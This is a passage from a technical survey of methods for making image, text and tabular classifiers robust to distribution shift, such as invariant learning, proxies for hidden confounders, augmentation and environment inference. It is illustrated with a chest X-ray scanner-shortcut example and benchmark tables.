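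The third task was to classify land cover from satellite data, with training data from outside Africa and test data from Africa. ERM was 58.3% accurate in Africa. ZIN reached 62.5% with climate records as metadata and 66.1% with latitude and longitude. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two ZIN results to the first condition, because climate helps to predict which plants grow in a place. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since location also predicts land cover, partly through climate. On new data from the training regions, ZIN with location was almost four percentage points less accurate than ERM.

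*Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares ZIN with later methods. The paper's own method, ECTR, also infers environments from metadata but gives extra weight to difficult examples within each environment. Its income task uses US census records and tests accuracy across groups defined by race and sex.

| Method | House prices, worst error | Smiling, worst accuracy | Land cover, accuracy in Africa | Income, worst accuracy |
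|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.64 | 47.1% | 58.4% | 78.5% |
| ZIN | 0.52 | 65.7% | 62.3% | 78.7% |
| ECTR | 0.46 | 71.2% | 63.8% | 81.2% |

ZIN still outperforms ERM on three of the four tasks, but not on the income task. The metadata for that task included education and hours worked, which affect income directly.

Wang and colleagues also shuffled the metadata among examples to see whether ECTR depended on them. On house prices, its average error rose from 0.41 to 0.51. On income, accuracy barely changed, and it was also similar when ECTR received the true groups. ECTR's gain on income therefore comes from something other than inferred environments, probably the extra weight on difficult examples. A developer can run the same check on any method that uses metadata, and if shuffling makes no difference, the metadata are not contributing.

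### Recovering a hidden confounder from one proxy

*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each patient belongs to one of a few unrecorded types, U. It also assumes that the distribution P(X, Y | U) is the same at every site and only the shares of the types, P(U), differ.

In the running example, the type of patient might qualify as U, but the scanner does not, because the proportion of patients scanned on it who have pneumonia depends on hospital policy. Suppose acute admissions get a portable scan only when very ill, while all patients recovering from an operation get one. A portable image is then a sign of pneumonia in the first type of patient but not in the second, and hospitals differ in their mix of the two.

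Nobody recorded the type, but the hospital has a ward code. Say that 90% of surgical patients and 10% of acute patients have the code for the surgical ward. If q(x) is the probability that a patient with image x is surgical, then

$$P(S=\text{surgical ward}\mid x)=0.9\,q(x)+0.1\,[1-q(x)]=0.1+0.8\,q(x).$$

The developer can learn the left-hand side by training a network to predict the ward from the image. But the developer does not know the figures 0.9 and 0.1, and other figures might fit equally well. Prashant and colleagues therefore make four assumptions.

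| Assumption | Meaning in the example |
|---|---|
| S is independent of X and Y, given U | Once the type is known, the ward code adds nothing about the image or the diagnosis |
| The matrix P(S \| U) has full rank | The types differ in their chances of each ward code, and no type's chances are a combination of the others' |
| Weak overlap: for every type u, some image has P(u \| x) ≥ η, where η > 1/2 | Some images clearly come from surgical patients and others from acute ones |
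| Support | The new hospital has no type of patient that was absent in training |

Weak overlap is almost the opposite of the overlap that reweighting needs, because it requires images that nearly give the confounder away.

If some images identify each type with certainty (η = 1), the predicted probability of the surgical ward ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. A developer can use those two endpoints as the missing figures and solve the equation for q(x) for every image. If the clearest images are 90% certain, the range is 0.18 to 0.82. A developer who used 0.18 and 0.82 as the missing figures would calculate q = 1 for an image whose correct value is 0.9.

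Prashant and colleagues prove a general bound on such errors. Let $\hat P$ be any other solution that satisfies the assumptions and reproduces the distribution of X and S. Once the types are listed in matching order,

$$\sup_x\big|P(U=i\mid x)-\hat P(U=i\mid x)\big|\le O\!\left(\frac{1-\eta}{2\eta-1}\right).$$

The fraction is 0 for η = 1, 0.01 for η = 0.99 and 0.125 for η = 0.9. At η = 0.6 it is 2, which is useless as a bound because an error in a probability cannot exceed 1. The proof shows that any two solutions are related by a matrix, and that images whose type is nearly certain force each entry of the matrix to be close to 0 or 1. The two solutions are therefore nearly the same except for the order of the types.

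They also prove that η approaches 1 as the input gains dimensions, provided each new dimension adds some minimum amount of information about U. This condition is doubtful for images, since a pixel often repeats its neighbours, so a larger image of the same chest doesn't necessarily reveal more about the patient's type.

### From the proxy to a prediction

In the first of two training stages, an encoder network estimates P(U | x), and a decoder, which is a table of the probabilities P(S | U), turns these estimates into a prediction of S. Many encoder–decoder pairs predict S equally well. In the example, a decoder with probabilities of 1 and 0 predicts S as well as the true one if the encoder's outputs stay between 0.1 and 0.9.

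To choose between them, the method adds a regulariser that penalises the largest variance of any decoder row. The true rows (0.9 and 0.1) have a variance of 0.16, and the rival rows (1 and 0) have 0.25. Prashant and colleagues prove that when η = 1, no rival has a smaller maximum row variance than the true decoder. Each true row is then the distribution of S for some actual image, so it is an average of the rival's rows, and its variance cannot exceed the largest of theirs. To find the number of types, they add one at a time until the prediction of S stops improving on validation data. On census data from California, South Dakota and Puerto Rico, this correctly gave three types.

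The second stage trains a mixture of experts, which has a separate final layer $E_u$ for each type on top of shared layers h:

$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\sum_u P(u\mid x)\,E_u(h(x)).$$

At a new hospital, the experts stay the same and only their weights change. Because U takes the place of the label in label shift, the method of Lipton and colleagues can estimate the new shares Q(U) from unlabelled images, without ward codes from the new hospital. Each expert's weight is then proportional to P(u | x)Q(u)/P(u).

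Suppose 20% of patients in the training data were surgical and the rest were acute, while at the new hospital 60% are surgical. In the training data, a particular image is equally likely to come from a surgical or an acute patient. The expert for acute patients gives it an 80% probability of pneumonia and the expert for surgical patients gives it 30%, so weighting them equally gives a prediction of 55%. At the new hospital, the weight on the surgical expert rises from 50% to 86%, and the prediction falls to 37%.

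The bound covers P(U | X) but not the experts. When an image could come from either type, X and Y determine only the average of the experts' predicted probabilities of pneumonia, and many pairs of predictions have the same average. The proxy could be used to identify the right pair, because patients with the same image but different ward codes have different mixes of types. But Prashant and colleagues train the experts on X and Y alone, so for such images the learned pair depends on the form of the network.

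The experiments include one artificial dataset and three tasks from US census data. In the census tasks, the confounder had two values, one of which made up 5% of the training data and 95% of the test data. The best competing methods were versions of IRM and a related method, VREx, and both received the true confounder in training.

| Task | Hidden confounder | Proxy | ERM | Best competitor | Mixture of experts |
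|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Three types | Artificial | 48.4% | 52.3% | 89.6% |
| Employment | Disability | Public insurance, independent living | 67.0% | 70.2% | 70.9% |
| Public health cover | Age group | Artificial, 80% accurate | 77.6% | 78.0% | 80.9% |
| Commute over 20 minutes | State | Artificial, 95% accurate | 55.2% | 56.2% | 65.8% |

The gain on the artificial data is large because the design is extreme, with one input's effect on the label reversing between types. Every method with a single predictor was close to chance on these data. The mixture of experts still reached 87.0% without the variance regulariser, so most of the gain comes from adapting the predictor to the type.

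Employment is the only one of the four tasks with a real proxy, and the method beats VREx there by 0.7 points, which is within the variation between runs. Its AUROC is more favourable, at 0.72 against 0.62 for VREx and 0.67 for IRM. Public insurance is also a questionable proxy for disability in this task, because losing a job can put someone on public insurance, which would violate the first assumption. The method looks promising when a good proxy exists, but there is little evidence that ordinary records contain one.

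### When the proxy cannot separate the types

The rank assumption fails if two types have the same distribution of S. Suppose some surgical patients are recovering from hip operations and others from heart operations, and the ward code does not distinguish them. We can then estimate the share of surgical patients from the data, but not how many had each operation. If a hazy image means something different in the two groups, several predictors fit the training data equally well but disagree at a hospital that does more heart surgery.

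In *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) group types that the proxy cannot distinguish into "latent equivalent classes". They prove that a unique predictor is still possible if the training sites mix these classes in sufficiently different proportions. For a given input, a matrix with one row per site and one column per class must have rank equal to the number of classes. They also assume that the differences that matter for the outcome lie between classes rather than within them.

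With one site, the matrix has a single row, so its rank is 1. Any informative proxy produces at least two classes, so a single hospital cannot use this remedy. Prashant and colleagues need only one site because they compare images instead of sites, but their method requires a proxy that separates every type. A hospital in this position would do better to look for a second record, such as the type of operation, and combine it with the ward code.

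### One predictor for every site, or one for each

ZIN is designed to learn a single predictor that works everywhere, and it discards any information whose meaning changes between sites. The mixture of experts keeps that information but uses it differently at each site, so it needs unlabelled images from each new hospital.

Reddy and colleagues argue that hidden confounders favour adaptation. They measure information as mutual information, I. If U influences both X and Y, and the task is either causal or anti-causal, they derive the following formula for a prediction $\hat Y$ made from features φ(X):

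$$I(Y;\hat Y)=I(\phi(X);Y\mid E)-I(\phi(X);Y\mid\hat Y).$$

The first term on the right is the information the features carry about the label within each site. The second is the part of that information the final classifier does not use. Since no term rewards features for being the same across sites, Reddy and colleagues conclude that a model should learn site-specific relationships.

The formula cannot be right in general, because it implies that features are exactly as informative in pooled data as they are within sites. For example, a shortcut that is right 90% of the time at one hospital and 10% at another of equal size is right half the time overall, so it carries no information in the pooled data but a lot within each hospital. This hardly changes if prevalence differs slightly between the hospitals, which would make U a cause of the label as well. The derivation uses the arrows in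 the causal graph to infer which of two amounts of information is larger, but the arrows do not determine this.

The same example supports the practical advice, because a classifier given the hospital as an input can reach 90% accuracy by following the shortcut at one hospital and reversing it at the other. In a simulated regression, Reddy and colleagues found that pooled data gave the wrong sign for the effect of X on Y. Adding each site's summary statistics, such as the mean of X, corrected the sign, and adding proxies for U improved the predictions further. A developer with one training site can use only the proxies, because the site's summary statistics are the same for every patient.

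Reddy and colleagues' evidence from real tabular data is weaker. XGBoost, a standard method that combines decision trees, averaged 77.0% accuracy at new sites, against 64.9% for IRM and 63.1% for VREx. However, averaging over randomly chosen settings, as they did, lowers the scores of methods that need careful tuning. XGBoost's accuracy was 69.9% with only clearly causal inputs, 76.7% with arguably causal ones added, and 77.0% with all inputs. Most of the benefit of adding inputs therefore came from ones that may well be causes. They also report that P(Y | X) changes strongly between sites, but for seven of the eight datasets their estimate is around 2, and information about a yes-or-no label cannot exceed 1 bit.

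A proxy used as an input can also do harm. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study an outcome with an observed cause A and an unobserved cause U:

$$Y=U+A+\text{noise},\qquad S=U-A+\text{noise},$$

where U, A and both noise terms have variance 1. The best predictor from A alone has a mean squared error of 2, and adding S reduces it to 1.5. Suppose a developer fits both predictors and then moves to a new site. If the average of U is higher there by 2, the errors are 6 without the proxy and 2.5 with it. If instead the new site measures S less precisely, with extra noise of standard deviation 2, the errors are 2 without the proxy and 2.5 with it.

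Unlabelled data can sometimes show which change has happened. The extra noise raises the variance of S from 3 to 7, while a higher average of U leaves the variance at 3. Zuo and Wang train a rule that uses such differences to decide, for each new site, whether to include the proxy. Learning the rule takes many training environments, 20 for each kind of shift in their simulation, but a developer with one site could check the variance by hand. Zuo and Wang also show that some changes look the same in unlabelled data. A laboratory instrument that reads 2 units too high shifts the average of S exactly as a real change in U would, but when the instrument is at fault, including the proxy makes predictions worse.

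The choice between the two aims therefore depends partly on what the developer will know about the new hospital. If the classifier must be final before anyone knows where it will go, only a single predictor is possible. If the new hospital can supply images, the developer does not need many to adapt the classifier. In the example with surgical and acute patients, a rule that recognises each type 90% of the time would estimate the surgical share to within about 6 percentage points (one standard error) from 100 images, and about 20 points from ten. But if the new hospital's scanner made acute patients look like surgical ones, P(X | U) would have changed, and the estimated share would be wrong however many images were used.

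## Supplying the missing variation by augmentation and pretraining

Metadata and proxies help only if the hospital's own images vary in the relevant way. A developer who knows how the portable scanner changes an image can create examples that the hospital lacks, such as healthy chests on that machine. This technique, called augmentation, adds altered copies of the training images and keeps their labels.

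Augmentation requires the developer to know a transformation t that changes a nuisance, such as the scanner's effect on the image, without changing the label. If X(c) is a patient's image on scanner c, an ideal transformation gives t(X(c)) = X(c′), the same patient's image on the other scanner. In the running example, adding a converted copy of every image gives 300 pneumonia images and 700 healthy ones on each scanner. Scanner and disease are then unrelated, so ERM learns the lung rule. Unlike reweighting, this works even if a combination of scanner and label is missing from the records.

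An imperfect transformation leaves part of the shortcut in place. If t copies the portable scanner's contrast but not the text the scanner prints on the film, the text still predicts pneumonia.

### Random image transformations

Developers who can't convert one scanner's images into another's often vary the images at random. Suppose the only trace of the portable scanner were inverted colours, like those of one manufacturer's images at Mount Sinai, and the colours matched the diagnosis for 80% of patients. Inverting a random half of the training images would make the colours useless for predicting the diagnosis. A weaker augmentation reduces a shortcut without removing it. If only a random tenth of the images were inverted, the colours would still match the diagnosis 74% of the time.

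Heidari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization*, build five artificial domains ("domain" is the usual word for a site in this literature). They make each one by applying three transformations to every training image. For one domain they change hue and contrast and invert bright pixels, and for another they rotate, shift and slant the image. Their method, BiSDG, also trains a second network that summarises the style of a batch of images and uses the summary to rescale the classifier's features.

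Whether a transformation preserves the label depends on the task. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9. Blurring a chest X-ray labelled pneumonia may erase a faint shadow, which would train the classifier to associate clear lungs with pneumonia. If haze is a sign of both the disease and the scanner, varying it at random discourages the classifier from using haze even to detect the disease, as a strong penalty does.

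### Adversarial augmentation

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, use a search to find difficult variations instead of a list of transformations. They want a classifier with a low worst-case risk over every distribution Q within a distance ρ of the training distribution P:

$$\min_f\ \sup_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\rho} R_Q(f).$$

D is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the images have to move to turn P into Q. Volpi and colleagues measure the movement in the network's own features φ, and make the distance infinite if any label has to change. To make the problem tractable, they replace the limit ρ with a price γ on distance. They can then search separately for a harder version of each image x₀ with label y:

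$$x^*=\arg\max_x\left[\ell(f(x),y)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_0)\rVert^2\right].$$

The algorithm trains the network for a while, changes each image in small steps that increase this expression, adds the changed images to the training data with their original labels, and repeats.

The search does not distinguish the disease from the scanner. Suppose the final layer is a logistic regression with weights a, and the labels are +1 and −1. If s is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label, then for large γ the search moves the features to about

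$$\phi(x_0)-\frac{s\,y}{\gamma}\,a.$$

The method changes each feature in proportion to its weight in the classifier. If the classifier uses both the lungs and the scanner, the altered image of a sick patient has healthier-looking lungs as well as fewer signs of the portable scanner, but is still labeled "pneumonia". The method uses only X and Y, so the impossibility theorem of Lin and colleagues applies to it. It relies on the added assumption that images with similar features should have the same label.

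Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. Accuracy improved on house numbers, synthetic digits and digits with coloured backgrounds, but fell on USPS, a set of handwritten digits very similar to MNIST. The best γ depends on how different the new site is, so a developer can't choose it by ordinary validation. Volpi and colleagues suggest training several models with different values of γ and using whichever is most confident about each image. This worked well on the digits, but a model that relies on a shortcut can be confident even when it is wrong.

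### Edits guided by a causal graph

A causal graph can show which part of an input to edit. In their skin-lesion example, Butler and colleagues suggest using an image generator to replace doctors' marks, which depend on local habits, with plausible skin. The developer can then compare predictions before and after the edit to see whether a classifier relies on the marks, or train a new classifier on the edited images.

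If the developer edits only the marked images, the classifier can use any trace the generator leaves as a new sign of malignancy, so unmarked images need similar edits on random patches of skin. A classifier trained only on unmarked skin has also had no training examples with marks, so the developer should either remove marks from the new clinic's images too or train on both the original and edited versions of each image.

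For text, *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) rewrites clinical notes as if another caregiver had written them. A doctor who mostly treats heart patients may have a recognisable style, which a model could use as a shortcut for predicting heart disease. To estimate a caregiver's effect on the text, the method takes patients whose last progress note and discharge summary have the same author. It matches them to similar patients whose progress note was by that author but whose summary was by someone else. A difference-in-differences comparison then subtracts the change from note to summary in one group from the change in the other, so that what remains reflects the new author rather than the patient's progress.

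When the task was to predict clinical conditions, the rewritten notes gave the best results on data from a different distribution, but didn't help on data like the training set. Simple rewriting that ignored the causal structure slightly improved results on data like the training set and made them worse on other data. A developer who compared the two methods on held-out notes from the same hospital would therefore have chosen simple rewriting, even though it did worse on data from a different distribution.

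Rewriting can also break the assumption that the label stays the same. *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration* (2025) shows notes in which a language model, told to change only the physician's style, left out critical medical information and invented other details. The paper uses these examples to motivate a competing method, so they show that such errors happen but not how often. A developer should have a clinician compare a sample of rewritten notes with the originals.

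### Two images of the same patient

The hospital may already have natural examples of label-preserving variation, because many patients have more than one X-ray. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, group images that share both a label and an identifier, such as a patient number, and penalise differences in the classifier's scores within each group. If group $S_j$ has average score $\bar f_j$ and there are m groups, the training objective is

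$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{i\in S_j}\big(f(x_i)-\bar f_j\big)^2.$$

For classification, f(x) in the penalty is the score before it is converted to a probability. If a patient's image scores 2 on the portable scanner and 0 on the fixed one, the group's mean is 1 and its variance is 1. A patient with a single image adds nothing to the penalty.

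Paired images can show the same patient on two scanners, so this penalty targets counterfactual invariance directly, whereas the independence conditions only compare groups of patients. The penalty doesn't require knowing which scanner took each image, or even how the images differ.

In a linear model, a small number of image pairs is enough to stop a classifier from using unstable features. Let the image be a function of the stable features V plus BW, where W contains d unstable features and B is a matrix. Two images of the same patient share V, so they differ by B(w − w′). A linear classifier with weights a gives both images the same score only if a·B(w − w′) = 0. If this holds for d pairs whose differences are linearly independent, the classifier's score cannot depend on W. These d pairs can all come from one hospital, whereas IRM needs more than d sites to identify the invariant predictor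 in the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove a version of this for logistic regression with unlimited data and an infinitely strong penalty. In that setting, their classifier reaches the lowest possible worst-case loss under arbitrarily large changes in W, while the loss of an ordinarily trained classifier has no upper limit. In a simulation with 20,000 examples, of which only 500 were additional images of an object already in the data, the penalty cut the error on shifted data from 51% to about zero.

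For small shifts, they also derive an approximation that holds for more general models:

$$\sup_{P'\in\mathcal P_\xi}R_{P'}(f)\approx R_P(f)+\sqrt{\xi}\;\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{SD}\big(\ell(f(X),Y)\mid Y,\mathrm{ID}\big)\big].$$

SD is the standard deviation of the loss within a group, and ξ limits the size of the shift relative to the variation within groups. The penalty therefore protects only against the kinds of variation found in the pairs. If each patient's two images come from the same scanner, it does not protect against a change of scanner.

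The two images in a pair must also show the same state of the disease. A patient who moves from the fixed scanner to the portable one has often become sicker, so a strong penalty on that pair would discourage the classifier from using signs of severity. Images taken on both machines on the same day avoid this problem. An image and its artificially altered copy can also serve as a pair, and Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen report that penalizing such pairs requires fewer altered copies than simply adding the copies to the training data.

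### Single-domain benchmarks

Single-domain generalisation is the task of training on one domain and performing well on others without seeing any data from them. One common benchmark, Digits, trains a small network on 10,000 MNIST images and tests it on four other sets of digits. Another, PACS, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Heidari and colleagues train on the photographs and test on the other three domains. Their comparison includes these average accuracies:

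| Method | Source of variation | Digits | PACS, trained on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 49.3% | Not listed |
| Volpi and colleagues | Adversarial search | 54.6% | 37.8% |
| RandAugment | Random choice of standard transformations | 66.4% | 44.6% |
| AdvST | Adversarial search among standard transformations | 80.1% | 64.1% |
| BiSDG | Five groups of standard transformations | 82.7% | 65.3% |

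Choosing changes at random from a good list worked better than an adversarial search without the list, and an adversarial search within the list worked much better than either. The list contains human knowledge about which changes leave an object recognisable, and that knowledge seems to account for much of the gain.

A method can also do well without adding any images. Cho, Kim and Kim (2025), in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, compare optimisers, which use the slope of the loss to update a network's weights. Their optimiser, GENIE, rescales the updates so that a few weights don't dominate training. Starting from a ResNet-50, a standard image network, they train and validate on one domain, test on the others, and average the results over every choice of training domain. Besides PACS, they use VLCS (four photograph collections), OfficeHome (everyday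 objects in four styles) and TerraIncognita (wild animals at four camera locations).

| Optimiser | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 49.5% | 60.4% | 45.9% | 22.8% | 44.7% |
| Adam | 64.3% | 56.2% | 50.7% | 33.5% | 51.2% |
| SAM | 57.7% | 66.7% | 59.2% | 26.8% | 52.6% |
| GENIE | 69.5% | 69.9% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 58.5% |

GENIE improves on Adam by 7.3 points on average. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because GENIE has no more information than Adam about which features are stable. GENIE balances a ratio comparing progress on new data with progress on the training data, and both sets of data come from the same distribution. The gain therefore depends on how the features GENIE favours happen to behave in these datasets.

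Cho and colleagues also tested CORAL, which aligns the features of different training domains. CORAL with Adam had the same accuracy as Adam alone on all four datasets, as expected with only one training domain.

*Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a pretrained text-to-image model to create extra training images. The method learns a description of each category from the training domain, then searches for styles unlike those it already has. Accuracy was 23 points higher than with ERM on PACS, 14 on VLCS and 8 on OfficeHome. The new optimiser GENIE improved on Adam by 5, 14 and 8 points, so on VLCS and OfficeHome it helped about as much as the image generator.

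These comparisons are rough because the baselines differ. On PACS, switching from SGD to Adam adds almost 15 points, more than many published methods gain. Xu and colleagues trained with SGD and used a smaller network for PACS and VLCS, so changing the optimiser might achieve part of the same gain.

The type of variation also has to match the shift. MixStyle, which blends the style statistics of different images, gained three points over ERM on PACS but none on VLCS. Xu and colleagues suggest it didn't help on VLCS because those domains differ mainly in background and viewpoint. On OfficeHome, MixStyle scored 39.0%, compared with 54.5% for ERM.

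### Pretraining as a hidden source of variation

Except on Digits, experiments on these benchmarks start from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled web photographs. The features therefore come from many cameras, places and photographers, and only the labels for the new task come from a single domain. ImageNet also has its own labels for some of the same objects, such as dogs and guitars.

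Some methods bring in still more outside data. When Xu and colleagues trained a network only on sketches from PACS, its accuracy on the other domains was 27.5%. Adding images generated from the prompt "a photo of a [category]" raised it to 66.9%. One of the test domains consists of photographs, so the network had in effect been trained on examples from a domain that was supposed to be new.

*Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization* (Heidari and Guo, 2025) openly uses outside information. It gives the training procedure the name of the test domain, such as "Art Painting", and uses CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, to move the classifier's features towards that domain. The method's accuracy on PACS was 60.3%, or 55.8% without the step that copies CLIP's image features.

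A large pretrained model may not need the training domain. In *Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLMs for Domain Generalization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o averaged 83.5% on the four datasets used to test GENIE, without training on them. The ResNet-50 methods in the same comparison reached 66.9% to 74.1%, even though they trained on several domains. PACS has been public since 2017, so GPT-4o may have seen some of the test images during pretraining.

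High scores on these benchmarks therefore measure how well a method combines labels from one domain with knowledge from elsewhere, and are not evidence that one site's data reveal the invariant features. Such a method can still be very useful to a hospital, depending on what the pretraining data cover. CLIP was 96.2% accurate on PACS but only 33.4% on TerraIncognita, where animals are often blurred, dark or partly hidden. Pretraining on unlabelled X-rays from other hospitals might cover the relevant variation better, but the developer would then have data from more than one site.

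Pretraining can improve a network's features, but it doesn't determine which ones the classifier will use. Suppose pretraining gives a network perfect detectors for both X1 and X2 in the two-feature example. A final layer trained on the site's labels will still rely on X2, because X2 matches those labels more often, even if the pretrained features are frozen.

### When only the association changes

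Augmentation doesn't remove a shortcut that the transformations leave intact. Suppose the developer adds a slightly rotated copy of every X-ray. This doubles the number of images for every combination of scanner and label, so the scanner predicts pneumonia as well as before. ERM learns the same combined rule, and its error still rises from 15.5% to 39.5% at a hospital that uses the scanners the opposite way. The images there may look exactly like those in training, so making the classifier tolerate unusual images doesn't help.

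The dementia example of Butler and colleagues is harder because a donepezil prescription is the same yes-or-no entry at every clinic, and only the reasons for prescribing the drug differ. The developer could switch the entry at random in half of the training records, but that would turn it into noise, which has the same effect as deleting it. The model would then have to use other inputs, such as the blood biomarker p-tau217, whose level does not depend on a clinic's prescribing policy. To keep using the prescription, the developer would need to know how the new clinic decides who gets the drug.

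## Methods that use nothing but inputs and labels

Suppose the hospital kept only the images and the diagnoses, and nobody knows how its scanners alter an image. The impossibility theorem of Lin and colleagues implies that these data are not enough to identify the invariant features, so a method that tries to remove a shortcut has to assume something about it. These methods usually assume that the shortcut is easier to learn than the real signs of the label, so a network learns it first.

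In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on digits whose colour matched the digit in 99% of images. Networks trained to name the digit were 50% accurate on images with unrelated colours, compared with 96% after training on unbiased data. When the task was to name the colour, accuracy stayed near 100%, even though the digit predicted the colour equally well. The networks used the shortcut only when it was easier than the task. When they used it, the loss on images that fitted the shortcut quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on the other images rose before it fell. Researchers can therefore use a network's early mistakes to find examples that contradict the shortcut.

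The assumption is plausible for a scanner that prints text on the film, since text is easier to recognise than a faint shadow. It is less plausible if the disease fills half the lung with fluid and the scanners differ only slightly in contrast. These methods might then treat the fluid as the shortcut.

### Inferring environments from mistakes

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose a method called EIIL, which creates artificial environments and then uses them in place of real sites. It has three steps:

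1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM.
2. Keep that model fixed and divide the training examples into two environments so that the model violates IRM's constraint as badly as possible.
3. Train a new model on the two environments with an invariance method, such as IRM or group DRO.

Let $\tilde\Phi(x_i)$ be the reference model's score for example i, and let $q_i(e)$ be the share of that example assigned to environment e. The second step looks for the assignment with the steepest slopes:

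$$\max_q\ \sum_{e=1}^{2}\left|\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac1n\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell\big(t\,\tilde\Phi(x_i),y_i\big)\Big|_{t=1}\right|.$$

Increasing t makes the model more confident, which lowers the loss on examples it gets right and raises the loss on examples it gets wrong. The loss in each environment changes fastest with t when one environment contains the correct predictions and the other contains the mistakes.

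In the two-feature example, ERM always predicts X2, so X2 is right 100% of the time in one environment and 0% in the other. X1 is right 75% of the time in both (0.6375/0.85 and 0.1125/0.15), so the invariance method keeps X1. The records would be the same if X2 were really the invariant feature, so EIIL would make the same division and keep the wrong feature. A reference model that followed X1 would lead the method to keep X2 instead, because X2 would then be right 85% of the time in both environments.

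Creager and colleagues show the same dependence on Colored MNIST by varying how often the label matches the digit's shape. When they matched more than 90% of the time, ERM learned the shape and did well, but EIIL failed. With a hand-coded reference model that used only colour, EIIL did well at every setting.

When digit shape predicts the label 75% of the time, as is usual in Colored MNIST, EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments. EIIL can do better because colour's accuracy differs far more between the two environments it infers than between the original two (80% and 90%). EIIL was also tested on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. It raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, while group DRO with the true groups reached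 84.6%.

### The same digits with the roles reversed

Lin and colleagues tested these methods on two datasets that match the two processes in their counterexample. X1 is the digit's shape and X2 is its colour. Shape is the invariant feature in the first dataset, and colour is in the second. At the test site, the spurious feature matches the label 10% of the time.

| Method | Test accuracy, shape invariant | Test accuracy, colour invariant |
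|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL beats ERM by more than 50 points on the first dataset and loses by more than 60 on the second. ERM's scores on both datasets are what we would expect from a classifier that follows colour in about 93% of the images where shape and colour disagree, and EIIL's are what we would expect from one that does so in only 10% to 12%. Each method therefore seems to have learned the same rule on both datasets, although its rule was right for only one of them. IRM, which had the environment labels, did well on both.

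A developer could not have predicted EIIL's test results from its training accuracy, which was 72.5% on the first dataset and 74.0% on the second, both well below ERM's. EIIL's average test accuracy over the two datasets is also slightly lower than ERM's, so a developer who doesn't know which feature is invariant would have no reason to prefer it. Choosing EIIL is justified only if the developer knows that the reference model learned the shortcut.

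Environment inference fails in the same way on graphs. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, two methods that infer environments for molecules and other graphs did worse than ERM.

### Giving the mistakes more weight

Learning from Failure trains two networks at once. The first is meant to rely on the shortcut, so Nam and colleagues train it with the loss $(1-p^q)/q$, where p is the probability it gives to the true label and q is between 0 and 1. The slope of this loss is $p^q$ times that of the log loss. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 has a multiplier more than four times that of an example with p = 0.1, so the network concentrates on examples it already finds easy. If the two networks' log losses on an example are $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, the second network gives that example a weight of

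$$\frac{\ell_1}{\ell_1+\ell_2}.$$

An example with losses of 3 and 1 gets a weight of 0.75, while one with losses of 0.1 and 1 gets 0.09.

When colour matched the digit in 99.5% of training images, this raised accuracy on unbiased images from 35% to 63%. Group DRO, which used the colour labels, reached 60%. Label noise may partly explain why Lin and colleagues got a much weaker result. A quarter of their labels disagree with the digit's shape, whereas Nam and colleagues' labels always match the digit.

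Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) propose a simpler method in *Just Train Twice*. They train an ordinary model for a limited time, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second model in which each of those examples counts λ times. This amounts to reweighting by a guessed confounder, and it works only if the first model relies on the shortcut and little else.

To see why, suppose the running example has 1,000 patients and the second model is flexible enough to learn the best rule for the weighted data. The table shows which rule it learns.

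| Weight λ | If the first model uses only the scanner | If the first model uses scanner and lungs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.75 | Scanner and lungs combined | Scanner and lungs combined |
| 1.75 to 3.1 | Scanner and lungs combined | Scanner only |
| 3.1 to 5.1 | Lungs only | Pneumonia for everyone except patients with clear lungs on the fixed scanner |

If the first model uses only the scanner, its mistakes are the 60 sick patients on the fixed scanner and the 140 well ones on the portable scanner, and with a moderate λ the second model learns the lung rule. If the first model instead uses the combined rule, it also misses 60 sick patients who had a portable scan but whose lungs look clear. Giving them more weight teaches the second model to diagnose pneumonia from the portable scanner alone, so no value of λ gives the lung rule. The first model's training therefore has to stop after it has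 learned to use the scanner but before it has learned to use the lungs.

On standard benchmarks, the first model's mistakes identify worst-group examples fairly well. On Waterbirds, they included 87.5% of the worst group, which made up 19% of the mistakes but 1.2% of the training data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% with ERM to 86.7%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 81.1%.

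### Training the first model to rely on the shortcut

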